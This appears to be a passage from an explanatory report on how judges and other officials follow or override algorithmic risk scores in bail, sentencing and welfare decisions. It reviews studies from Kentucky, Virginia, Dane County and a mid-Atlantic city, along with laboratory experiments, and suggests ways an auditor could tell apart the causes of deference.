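The judge made slightly fewer wrong decisions with the tool, but this estimate is much less certain than the one for the share of signature bonds. The 95 percent interval runs from 9 points fewer errors to 5.5 points more, and the trial could reliably detect only a change of about 10 points or more. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for facts about each case, which may narrow the interval. They report that the error rate was unchanged and that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. That is a fair description, but the result is also consistent with a worthwhile improvement or some harm.

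The researchers also compared the judge with the tool acting alone, even though the PSA never decided a case. The outcome of a signature bond is known when the judge gave one against the tool's advice, but not when the judge required cash bail and the tool would not have. For the unknown outcomes, they calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had. When the two disagreed, the tool was usually harsher than the judge, so most of the outcomes are known and the comparison is informative. The PSA alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required more unnecessary cash bail. A large language model tested in the same way also did worse than the judge.

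How much worse the tool is depends on how one weighs new crimes against unnecessary cash bail. Someone who considers a new crime far more serious will mind the tool's harshness less, and Imai and colleagues make the same point about its recommendations. Cash bail is also only a rough proxy for jail, because some people pay it and go home, and some with a signature bond stay in custody on an immigration hold.

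Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their figures as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final results. The full trial ran for thirty months, so a complete analysis should be able to detect smaller effects.

### A recommendation that stopped at 13 points

Agencies rarely randomize their tools, but sometimes a rule provides a recommendation in some cases and not in others that are nearly the same. From June 2011, Kentucky's bail law recommended no money bail for defendants who scored 13 points but made no recommendation for those who scored 14. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this cutoff to separate the influence of a recommendation from that of a prediction.

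Kentucky judges usually set bail by phone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a court officer called the judge, described the defendant and the alleged offense, and could mention the risk band. The judge decided within a few minutes. After the law took effect, the officer had to give the band and also passed on any recommendation. To override the recommendation, the judge had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

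Albright had about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Her simplest method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that the rule affected with the change over the same period in a group that it did not:

effect = (share after − share before, low and moderate risk) − (share after − share before, high risk)

When the recommendations began, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who received bail without a money condition rose from 31 percent by about 15 to 20 percentage points. There was no similar increase among high-risk defendants. After controlling for the charge, the judge, the county and the defendant's record, Albright estimates an increase of 15 to 17 points, about half of the starting share.

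Subtracting the change among high-risk defendants removes anything that affected everyone, such as crowded jails or a general shift in judges' attitudes. The method fails if something else changed at the same time for only one group. This was a danger in Kentucky because the law had about 110 sections. One required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, which would have kept some minor offenders from reaching a judge. Albright therefore left out the offenses that this section covered. The method also assumes that outcomes for the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. The data from before the law support this, but they cover less than three months.

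Her other method looks only at defendants close to the cut-off. People on either side are very similar, but they still differ in two ways unrelated to the recommendation. The label changes from moderate to high, and the share with an earlier felony conviction jumps from around 40 to 60 percent. Both differences existed before June 2011, so Albright measured the jump in lenient bail at the cut-off before and after the law and took the difference.

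| Cut-off | What changes there | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 points | The band and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between 5 and 6 points | The band only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Only 16 percent of defendants who scored 14 got lenient bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of nearly 40 percent.

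This figure may be slightly too high, because officers did not have to mention the band before the law. Some of the 6.2 points could come from judges who would not previously have been told that a defendant was "moderate" or "high". Albright used the lower cut-off to estimate how often judges were already using the band. The recommendation is the same on both sides of that cut-off, so any jump there should reflect the band alone. The jump before the law was 80 percent as large as the jump afterwards (7.9 ÷ 9.9), which suggests judges were already using the band in about 80 percent of cases.

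The correction for the other 20 percent depends on how much the label itself matters at the higher cut-off. The jump there before the law was 6.5 points, so the label's full effect can be at most 6.5 ÷ 0.80, or about 8.1 points:

lowest estimate = 6.2 − (0.20 × 8.1) = 4.6 points

The recommendation therefore increased lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30 to 40 percent, for people near the cut-off. Earlier drafts gave 40 to 50 percent. The April 2025 draft reports similar figures before the correction, with increases of about 40 percent at the cut-off and 50 percent for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

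The range of 30 to 40 percent understates the uncertainty. It accounts for uncertainty about the labels but treats the four measured jumps as exact, even though the two from before the law are based on only twelve weeks of data. The simpler method also gives a larger effect, 10.1 points, for people who scored exactly 13. The evidence that the recommendation had an effect is stronger than the evidence for how large the effect was.

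Albright also looked at people arrested for a misdemeanor who had scored zero, meaning that none of the tool's risk factors applied. Judges would already have known that these people were low risk, so the label gave them almost no new information. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent, which suggests that judges were responding to the state's recommendation.

The Kentucky figures may not apply to other tools, because the state legislature had written the recommendation into law and judges may give that more weight than advice from a software company or a manager. The study does show that the recommendation needs to be tested separately from the score, which Hausman could not do at ICE because the agency changed both at once.

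Kentucky judges still often overrode the recommendation. A rise of 15 to 20 points from the starting 31 percent means they followed it in only about half of the cases where it applied, so it influenced their decisions but was not binding in practice.

### Before and after in Kentucky and Virginia

The easiest design compares decisions before and after an agency introduces a score. It needs no cut-off or comparison group, but it assumes that nothing else affecting the decisions changed at the same time. Kentucky's citation rule shows how that assumption can fail. If police stop arresting people for minor offenses, the people who still come before a judge face more serious charges on average. The release rate could then fall even if every judge treated each kind of case as before.

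A longer before-and-after study can still show whether an effect lasts, which a single average misses. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, examined the same Kentucky law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly and then fell back as judges returned to their old habits.

Stevenson's and Albright's findings are compatible. Albright measured whether the judge required money, while Stevenson also measured whether the person got out of jail. Many defendants with money bail pay it and go home, so a judge who drops the requirement for them changes the decision but not the outcome. Albright's main estimates also combine two years of decisions after the law, so they cannot be used alone to tell whether the effect was shrinking. An auditor should measure both the decision and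 the outcome and say which one an estimate describes.

Stevenson also studied the combined effect of everything the law changed. That is useful to a legislator who wants to know whether the reform worked, but testing the recommendation itself requires Albright's narrower comparison.

In 2003 Virginia introduced a sentencing risk tool meant to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison and jail. This is not the tool that raised the top of Christopher Brooks's recommended range. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied what judges did with the 2003 tool.

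They found that the scores influenced sentences. People with higher scores received longer sentences than they would have before, and people with lower scores received shorter ones. These changes largely offset each other, so the tool produced no detectable fall in overall incarceration. A study that looked only at the average sentence would have missed the tool's influence, just as comparing the two totals of 705 signature bonds in Dane County would miss the judge's shifts. The main test should therefore be whether decisions follow the scores more closely once officials can see the scores.

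Virginia judges also overrode the tool frequently, in patterns that an average override rate would not have shown. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, reports that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the tool's advice. Judges were systematically lenient toward young defendants, although youth raises the estimated risk of reoffending. The departures linked to race were toward longer sentences for black defendants.

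The tool's influence in Virginia declined over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were gradually handing their decisions over to the tool. The result of a study may therefore depend on when it was done. A test in the first year, when training is fresh and managers are paying attention, could overstate a tool's lasting influence. An early test could also understate it in an office where staff come to trust the tool or where new staff have never worked without it. An agency that tested influence only at launch can't assume that the result still holds five years later.

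### What the reviews cover

Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies in a 2019 meta-analysis, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize. Risk tools were associated with lower incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and slightly lower reoffending (0.85). The percentage change implied by an odds ratio depends on the starting rate. If a court would have incarcerated 40 percent of people without a tool, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 0.63 gives odds of 0.42, or about 30 percent incarcerated.

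A fall from 40 to 30 percent would be a large change for a court system, and much larger than any found in the Dane County trial, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small. The quality of the studies is a better reason for doubt. Viljoen and colleagues rated more than half of them as having a serious risk of bias and considered the overall evidence weak. Courts often adopt a risk tool as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, so a simple before-and-after estimate of the tool's effect will also include the effects of the rest of that effort.

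Pooled incarceration rates also show only whether courts become more lenient on average after adopting a tool, not how much the tool influences individual decisions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely on them too much. They cite the Dane County trial, the frequent overrides in several studies, the tools' declining influence in Virginia, and a laboratory experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing a tool's advice.

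The first part of this conclusion depends heavily on the trial, which the review calls "reasonably powered". The trial was large enough to detect a large change in bail practice, but not a change of 2 or 3 percentage points in the use of cash bail, and it was much less informative about accuracy. The review also omits Albright's study, in which a recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 percent or more near the cut-off. That increase is hard to call modest, although in percentage points it is close to the rise in agreement in Dane County. The two results look so different partly because Albright's figure is relative to a base of 16 percent.

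The second part, about over-reliance, is better supported for judges. No court study described here shows judges following a tool nearly all the time. But frequent overrides are only indirect evidence of independence, as the Kentucky results show.

The review covers English-language studies of pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions, mostly in the United States, published between 2010 and 2025. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose the studies through targeted searches and their own knowledge of the field, and they warn that the selection may be incomplete. They do not cover immigration detention, including Hausman's study, or police officers who rate the danger to abused women, or job center staff who sort the unemployed. The lowest override rates in this field come from such offices, where staff answer to managers and often handle many cases. The finding that American judges do not over-rely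 on risk scores is therefore no evidence that an immigration officer or a caseworker decides independently.

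## Why officials follow a score or set it aside

Judges in the American court studies often overrode risk tools, while ICE officers almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. An auditor who has measured such a pattern still has to explain it, because the remedy depends on the cause. For example, if judges reject a tool's recommendation of drug treatment because the county has no treatment places, a more accurate tool won't change their decisions.

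Researchers have found evidence for four broad reasons why officials follow a score or set it aside. A score can change what officials believe about a person, or who is blamed if something goes wrong. The organization can reward officials for using the score or make using it a nuisance. Officials may also lack the information or time to judge a case for themselves.

### Anchors and automation bias

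Automation bias leads people either to miss a system's errors or to follow it without considering evidence against it, according to *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019). A related tendency is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes an opposite tendency in some people, "algorithm aversion", which is a preference for human judgment even when the evidence clearly favors the algorithm.

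The results of two laboratory studies from 2019 seem to conflict on how much a score changes people's judgments. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 Americans, most of whom reported jury experience, to predict whether defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. Each participant read 50 short case descriptions, and for each one made a prediction, saw a computer program's prediction, and then predicted again. The researchers told participants that the program was right 68 percent of the time.

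When participants disagreed with the program, they switched to its answer in 340 of 1,458 cases, or 23 percent. They changed 390 of all 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 percent, but that total includes 3,692 cases where they already agreed with the program and had no reason to change. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite this experiment, with a figure of 7 percent, as a sign that advice has a modest effect.

The choice of denominator also affects which kind of advice looks more persuasive. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that lenient advice had the stronger effect, because they put the chance of a change at 8.45 percent after lenient advice and 5.7 percent after harsh advice. Their counts of disagreements point the other way:

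| Program's prediction | Participants disagreed before seeing it | Participants disagreed afterwards | Net fall in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 309 of 1,648 | 229 of 1,648 | 26% |
| Will not reoffend | 1,149 of 3,502 | 939 of 3,502 | 18% |

Participants initially disagreed with lenient predictions much more often than with harsh ones, so they had more answers to change. When they did disagree, harsh advice was at least as persuasive as lenient advice. The gap between 26 and 18 percent could be due to chance, since the same 103 people made all the predictions, but it is a reason not to assume that officials resist harsh advice more.

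Green and Chen ran their experiment with 554 online workers. Each worker estimated how likely 25 defendants were to miss court or be rearrested before trial, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Chance determined who saw a risk score next to the description: 304 people did and 250 did not. Because both groups assessed defendants from the same pool of 500, the researchers could measure influence as a fraction:

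influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

A result of 0 means the score made no difference, and 1 means people moved all the way to it. Suppose a defendant's risk score is 50 percent. People who can't see the score put the risk at 30 percent, and people who can see it say 42 percent on average. That is a move of 12 points across a 20-point gap, so the influence is 0.6. Green and Chen found an average of 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment.

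The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Green and Chen's participants could adjust an estimate, for example from 30 to 40 percent. Participants in the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues answered yes or no and rated their confidence, so advice could make them less confident without changing their answer or adding to the 7.6 percent. They also had to answer before they saw the advice, whereas Green and Chen showed the score together with the facts. Among the 156 participants in Green and Chen's study who described their method, 79 used the score as a starting point and 58 formed their own view first. Seeing the score early may have given it more influence, though neither experiment tested this.

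Other experiments point to anchoring. In the first of two related experiments, showing people an algorithm's predictions had no significant effect on their assessments of reoffending, but the second found that the scores acted as anchors.

These participants were lay people. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) cautions that such findings may not apply to experts, because online workers are not representative of them and make predictions rather than decisions. The experiments are good evidence that a score can shift a person's judgment, but they are weak evidence of the size of the effect on judges.

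Green and Chen's participants also couldn't tell how accurate the score was, and the more confident they were, the worse they tended to perform. But they could generally tell how heavily they had relied on the score. Asking officials how heavily they rely on a score is therefore a reasonable start, at least if they have nothing to fear from answering.

An auditor can recognize that a score is changing what officials believe when their own estimates of risk move with it. The most useful cases have a score that is wrong because of a clerical error and a file that contains the correct facts. If an officer's notes call a person dangerous and only the mistaken score supports this, the score has probably changed the officer's belief.

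### Following advice about some people and not others

Automation bias should affect officials' decisions about everyone the tool scores, but selective adherence depends on who is being scored. Researchers in the Netherlands tried to separate the two. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and said the prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias. In a second experiment, they varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person.

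The test for automation bias compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human expert, so it could show whether people defer more to machines but would miss people who defer too readily to both. The researchers reportedly repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants and found no selective adherence. The repeat took place soon after the country's childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

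In Green and Chen's American experiment, a score higher than people's unaided estimate had more influence when the defendant was black (0.68) than when the defendant was white (0.54). The estimate of this difference is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.25. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both groups.

Participants matched the score exactly in 40.8 percent of predictions for black and white defendants alike, but they went above it in 30 percent of predictions about black defendants and 22 percent of those about white defendants. An agreement rate would not have shown this difference.

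Many of these departures seem to have come from double counting. Participants were more likely to go above the score for people with more arrests, more convictions or a missed court date, although the score already included those facts. Black defendants in the data had longer records on average, so double counting raised estimates of their risk more often. Once the researchers accounted for such facts, race had no separate significant effect on departures from the score, though it still affected how much a high score raised participants' estimates.

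*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened racial gaps in pretrial release. But Green and Chen cite an analysis of Kentucky's reform that found no effect on racial disparities.

To look for selective adherence, an auditor should compare override rates between groups of people with the same recommendation and similar records. The auditor should also read the written reasons for overrides. If they mostly repeat facts already included in the score, officials may be counting the same evidence twice.

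### Who gets the blame

A judge's mistake is obvious when someone they released commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a person they detained would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to detain, whatever the law requires.

A recommendation can change this calculation even if it gives the official no new information. In an invented example, a judge releases people only when the expected blame is smaller than the trouble of detaining them, such as complaints about a crowded jail. Give that trouble a value of 1. The highest risk of a new crime that the judge will accept is then:

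highest acceptable risk = trouble of detaining ÷ blame if the released person offends

| Tool's recommendation | Blame if the released person offends | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5% |
| Release | 8 | 12.5% |
| Detain | 40 | 2.5% |

If the judge puts a defendant's risk at 10 percent, the judge releases the defendant only when the tool recommends it. The judge's estimate is the same in all three rows, but the recommendation changes the consequences of a mistake. This could explain why Kentucky's recommendations led to more lenient bail even for defendants judges already knew were low risk. Green and Chen cite research on a similar effect, in which automated tools create a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their decisions.

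*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tests how judges respond to increased public scrutiny by comparing bail judges who were up for reelection in competitive partisan elections with judges who were not. Just before an election, the judges who faced voters became much more likely to follow the tool's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new crimes, changed little.

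The data covered 38,953 hearings from November 2016 to July 2019, and 17 of the 55 judges faced reelection. Over the whole period, those 17 released 68 percent of the people the tool recommended detaining, and the other judges released 67 percent. An auditor who looked only at these averages would conclude that elections made no difference. The timing is hard to explain by trust in the tool, because there is no obvious reason for trust to rise before an election and fall soon after. Still, 17 judges are a small group, and they all faced voters in the same year.

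Fear of blame can also lead judges to depart from a tool's advice. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* cites earlier work by the same three economists, who found that judges became more likely to depart from the advice in order to be harsher after highly publicized events, such as the arrest of another released defendant for a violent crime. Judges also became stricter before elections, when they followed the tool more.

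These findings complicate the idea that accountability protects against automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which social accountability reduced that bias, and describes this as important for elected judges. Accountability may well make people more careful if they must answer for both kinds of mistake, but voters can see only one kind.

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large US counties in 2022 and 2023. They made up 44 percent of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there. Several said they feared seeing a decision in the news. One admitted that he sometimes cited the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed.

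Esthappan also spent 50 hours observing hearings in one of the counties. Most began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was politically inconvenient, judges routinely said they were deciding "despite" it. Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively to make punitive decisions seem legitimate. But the judge who cited the score against a victim's wishes used it to resist pressure to lock someone up, so judges can also use a score to justify leniency.

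Fear of blame is a likely cause of overrides when officials mostly override in the direction that carries less public risk, or when override rates shift before an election or after a notorious crime. The auditor should first check that the cases themselves did not change. To check this, Angelova and colleagues tracked defendants' scores, the share of felony charges and the number of charges.

### What the organization rewards

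In another part of their study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid some participants according to their answers. Bonuses for correct predictions did not make people more likely to change their minds after seeing the advice, but bonuses for agreeing with the program did. The share of changed predictions rose from 7.6 percent to about 14 percent under a mild version of this scheme, and to 15 to 16 percent under a version with heavier penalties for departing from the advice and being wrong.

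Each scheme had only 20 participants, and bonuses and penalties of 10 to 50 pence per answer are a crude substitute for career consequences. Still, an organization may be able to raise its agreement rate by rewarding agreement with the tool, even if nobody trusts it more.

Managers have more power over some officials than others. Hausman notes that ICE officers lack the prestige and independence of judges. The judges in the election study released about two thirds of the people the tool recommended detaining, while ICE officers almost never did so. The comparison is rough, because the tools and the people were different and immigration law makes detention the default. But the difference is large enough that an auditor should always find out who can discipline, promote or overrule the official.

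Judges may also go along with tools they doubt. In a 2019 national survey that Esthappan cites, 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, but 79 percent said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. At least 16 percent therefore usually decided in line with the tool without usually agreeing with its scores. Some of them may have reached the same decision for their own reasons, so the survey is only weak evidence that judges follow tools they doubt.

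Organizations can also make a tool easy to ignore. Early in the pandemic, Pennsylvania told its criminal courts to consult a new sentencing tool meant to identify people who could receive alternatives to prison. Pruss interviewed 23 criminal judges and other legal officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Some did not know they were supposed to use it, and one did not know whether the recommendation would arrive by email or some other way.

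Judges who did find the tool got little from it. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had decided not to show them the risk scores. For low-risk and high-risk defendants, the tool only encouraged the judge to order more information, usually a presentence report. In many counties, judges could learn the same facts by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days, which might keep someone facing a minor sentence in jail longer.

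Most of these judges worried about racial bias and dehumanization, but Pruss considers those concerns secondary. Most wanted more data at sentencing, and even judges who called themselves "cheerleaders" for risk tools dismissed this one. She treats the case as support for abolishing tools that predict reoffending, but the interviews better support the narrower conclusion that judges ignore advice when it takes up their time and gives them little information.

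In Virginia, judges had a more useful recommendation but not always the means to follow it. In 2016, 46 percent of the drug and property offenders the state assessed with its tool scored low enough to qualify for an alternative to prison or jail. Judges gave an alternative to 42 percent of that group. That rate varied widely between judges and between court districts.

In a survey of Virginia judges, a strong majority agreed that sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account, but a strong majority also said they lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. The use of alternative sentences varied with the availability of local behavioral health services. Some judges objected to the tool itself, and one compared using it to consulting psychics. In the sentencing data, however, a judge who rejects the score looks the same as one who believes it but has no adequate alternative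 to prison.

Officials who see a tool as a threat may resist it in less visible ways. Pruss describes fieldwork by the sociologists Sarah Brayne, who studied Los Angeles police officers using crime prediction software, and Angèle Christin, who studied prosecutors and judges using a pretrial risk tool. Both groups felt that managers could use the technology to monitor them and limit their discretion. According to Esthappan, judges in one Southern courtroom effectively ignored the scores, while other research found that court officers adjusted the criteria to get results closer to their own view.

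Discretion then moves from the judge to the officer who fills in the form. This leaves defendants worse off in one respect, because they can challenge a judge's reasons in court but may never learn that an officer chose between two possible answers.

Organizational causes tend to produce differences between offices rather than between individual officials. An auditor should check whether override rates change when a manager leaves, when a county opens a treatment center or when an agency changes how it assesses staff. The auditor can also ask a few officials to find the recommendation in a real file. If they can't, a high override rate is evidence of a problem with the filing system rather than of disagreement with the score.

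### Flags without reasons and files without time

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model to select benefit claims for manual checks and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The staff who reviewed the flagged files reportedly did not know why the model had flagged them.

A reviewer in that position can't check how the model produced the flag. Suppose a file shows a low income and a missing receipt. The reviewer doesn't know whether the income contributed to the flag, and may count the two as separate reasons for suspicion even if the income caused the flag. Green and Chen's participants made a similar mistake with criminal records. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in the file still can't dismiss the flag, because it might reflect something the reviewer can't see. Asking the parent for more proof can then seem safer than closing the case.

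These reviewers reportedly lacked the evidence they needed to reject a flag. Calling this automation bias would be misleading, because people with automation bias neglect evidence they already have. Training the reviewers to be more skeptical would not have helped them work out which flags to doubt.

A shortage of time can have a similar effect, because officials can't use evidence they don't have time to read. Court staff told Esthappan that pretrial hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, and most often about five minutes. One judge received the reports only as each case was called. Another said that he looked at the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed with it, but went straight to the number when he was in a hurry and hadn't prepared.

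*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance on decision aids. But officials in a hurry may also ignore a tool if that is quicker. Looking at the score saved the unprepared judge time. Judges in Pennsylvania who followed the tool had to order a report and wait for it, so ignoring the recommendation was quicker.

The average time per case can also hide the cases in which officials use their discretion. Esthappan watched one judge decide six cases within half an hour using a standard script. In the next case, the defendant faced a battery charge involving a high-capacity gun magazine, and his lawyer argued for release, citing his low score. The judge interrupted and ordered detention, saying the charge outweighed the score. She had told Esthappan months earlier that the tool overlooked such weapons. An auditor who watched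 only the first six cases might have concluded that she never departed from her routine.

An agency's own records allow a more direct test of whether time matters than interviews or laboratory tests do. An auditor can compare override rates on busy and quiet days in the same office. Suppose officers override 12 percent of recommendations on days when they have 10 files each and 4 percent on days when they have 30. If the files are similar, lack of time is the likely reason for the difference. The comparison fails if busy days bring in a different kind of case, as they may after a large police operation.

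For cases like the Dutch one, the auditor should look at the screen reviewers use and check what information it shows. A reviewer who sees only a flag can reject it only by guessing. The auditor can then interview reviewers to find out what they do when they find nothing wrong, and whether closing a flagged file takes more work than keeping it open.

### When several causes fit

A single override rate is often consistent with all these explanations. Suppose caseworkers in a welfare office reject only 1 percent of a tool's recommendations to investigate a family. They may believe the score, fear a scandal, want to please a manager or have no time to read the file.

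An auditor can start to separate these causes by asking caseworkers to estimate the risk in a sample of cases before and after they see the score. If their estimates move toward the score, it is affecting their judgment. If their estimates stay the same but their decisions still follow the score, they are complying with a score they don't believe, and the auditor should look for fear of blame and pressure from managers. The test works only if managers can't see individual answers, because caseworkers who fear their managers may report the estimate they think is expected.

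Fear of public blame and pressure from managers can be hard to tell apart, but they should affect different cases. Fear of blame should be strongest where a child could be seriously hurt, and much weaker in a dispute over a small payment. If caseworkers follow the score as closely in minor cases as in serious ones, pressure from managers is the more likely explanation, though habit or lack of time could produce the same pattern.

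To test whether missing information is the problem, the agency could show the main reasons for the score in a random half of the files. If caseworkers reject 6 percent of recommendations in those files and still only 1 percent in the others, many of them were evidently willing to disagree with the tool but lacked grounds to do so. If the rate stays at 1 percent in both halves, the missing reasons were probably not what held caseworkers back, unless they had no time to read the reasons they were shown.

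## Whether overrides make decisions better

Whether officials depart from a score and whether their departures improve decisions are separate questions. If caseworkers begin to reject more of a tool's recommendations, they are exercising more discretion, but the families they deal with may be no better off, because an official can think independently about every case and still do worse than the tool.

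*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence. It examines bail judges' decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. The figures are in this working paper, and the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 repeats the main results.

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges, who overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and 54 percent of detention recommendations. The city's tool rates a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It recommends detention only for people who score 6 on the second scale, about 16 percent of defendants. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention, so the judges were responding to the tool. But they also overrode it often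 enough for researchers to study the effects of their overrides.

### Comparing a judge with the tool

Judges in this city may consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which here means a missed court date or a new arrest. The law directs them to release most people while keeping misconduct low. A judge can lower the misconduct rate among released defendants by detaining more people, even without any skill at telling defendants apart. Comparing that rate with the one the tool would have achieved is therefore not enough to show whether the judge made better decisions.

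In an invented example, 1,000 people come before a judge:

| Who decides | People released | Later misconduct | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 700 | 105 | 15% |
| The tool, at its own cut-off | 900 | 144 | 16% |
| The tool, releasing as many people as the judge | 700 | 84 | 12% |

The judge looks slightly better than the tool in the first two rows, but only because the judge detained 200 more people. If the tool also released just 700 people, starting with the lowest scores, the rate would be 12 percent. The measure that Angelova and colleagues use is this difference:

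effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The effect here is 15 − 12 = 3 points, so the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate. A judge who was stricter than the tool but ranked defendants in the same order would have had a rate of 12 percent and an effect of zero. The measure therefore separates a judge's skill at ranking defendants from the judge's strictness.

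In practice, nobody can observe the tool's total of 84 people who would commit misconduct. Suppose the judge and the tool would both release the same 500 people, 50 of whom commit misconduct. The judge also releases 200 people whom the tool would detain, and 55 of them commit misconduct. The tool would release 200 others whom the judge detained, and 34 of them would have committed misconduct. Because those 200 were in jail, no record could contain the 34. This is the selective labels problem that also arose in Dane County.

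Researchers can't reliably tell how many judges did worse than the tool by guessing how detained people would have behaved if released. The share of the city's judges who did worse could be anywhere from zero, if every detained person would have missed court or been arrested, to as high as 98 percent, if none would have.

Angelova and colleagues used differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court sits around the clock, and judges cover it in shifts. Among people arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determines who gets which judge, so all the judges see a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release almost everyone below a given score. Their cases show how nearly all defendants below that score behave when released, including those a stricter judge would have detained.

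For each score cut-off, the researchers plotted every judge's misconduct rate against that judge's release rate and fitted a line through the points. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off were released. The estimates for different cut-offs gave them the tool's misconduct rate at different release rates.

The method works only if some officials release nearly everyone in a group. It could not work in ICE's New York office, which detained 97 percent of low-risk people without bond in 2018. When an agency releases so few people, there is little evidence about whether detention was necessary.

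### What the judges' overrides achieved

The tool recommended releasing 84.5 percent of defendants, and the researchers estimate that 13.8 percent of them would have committed misconduct if all had been released. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, of whom 15.9 percent committed misconduct. Because the two release rates are so close, the gap of about 2 points in misconduct is a rough estimate of the difference between the judges and the tool. In the full comparison, which matches each judge's own release rate, the estimated misconduct rate is 2.4 points higher under the judges than under the tool, or about 20 more people per 1,000 defendants.

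Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. Allowing for sampling error, the share who did worse could plausibly range from 78 percent to nearly 100 percent.

They also report that 69 percent of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. The evidence for this finding is much weaker. The plausible range is about 42 to 97 percent, so most judges may have done better than a lottery.

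The paper also estimates that if the city had released everyone, the misconduct rate would have been 14.7 percent, lower than the 15.9 percent under the judges' decisions. Both rates count only people who are released, so the lower rate doesn't mean fewer incidents. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom 132 committed misconduct. If all 1,000 had been released, the estimate implies that 147 would have. The city would have had 15 more people missing court or facing a new arrest, and 170 more people free.

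Those figures also imply that about 9 percent of the people the judges detained would have committed misconduct if released, well below the rate among the people they did release. If so, the judges were often detaining the wrong people. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of 1 point. If the true figure were 15.7 percent, the rate among detained people would be about 15 percent, close to the rate among those released.

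The main result held up when the researchers changed the method. When they extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst or best about everyone else, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. Results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, so it is unlikely that the judges were accepting more missed court dates in exchange for fewer serious crimes.

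In Dane County, by contrast, the tool alone did worse than the judge. That comparison penalized the tool for being harsher than the judge, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness from theirs. Both results could hold for the same tool, because a tool can rank people well and still recommend too much detention.

### Which judges did better

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others did for people with similar scores and records. An auditor can't identify good judgment from an override rate, even one broken down by direction. Judges' experience, race, gender and political party didn't predict their performance either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested several characteristics and this estimate is imprecise.

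The difference seems to come from how judges used information outside the tool's formula. Judges received a report that included the charges in detail, the person's address and sometimes a warning from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave less weight than the better judges to aggravating factors that did predict it, such as an officer's view that the person posed a threat.

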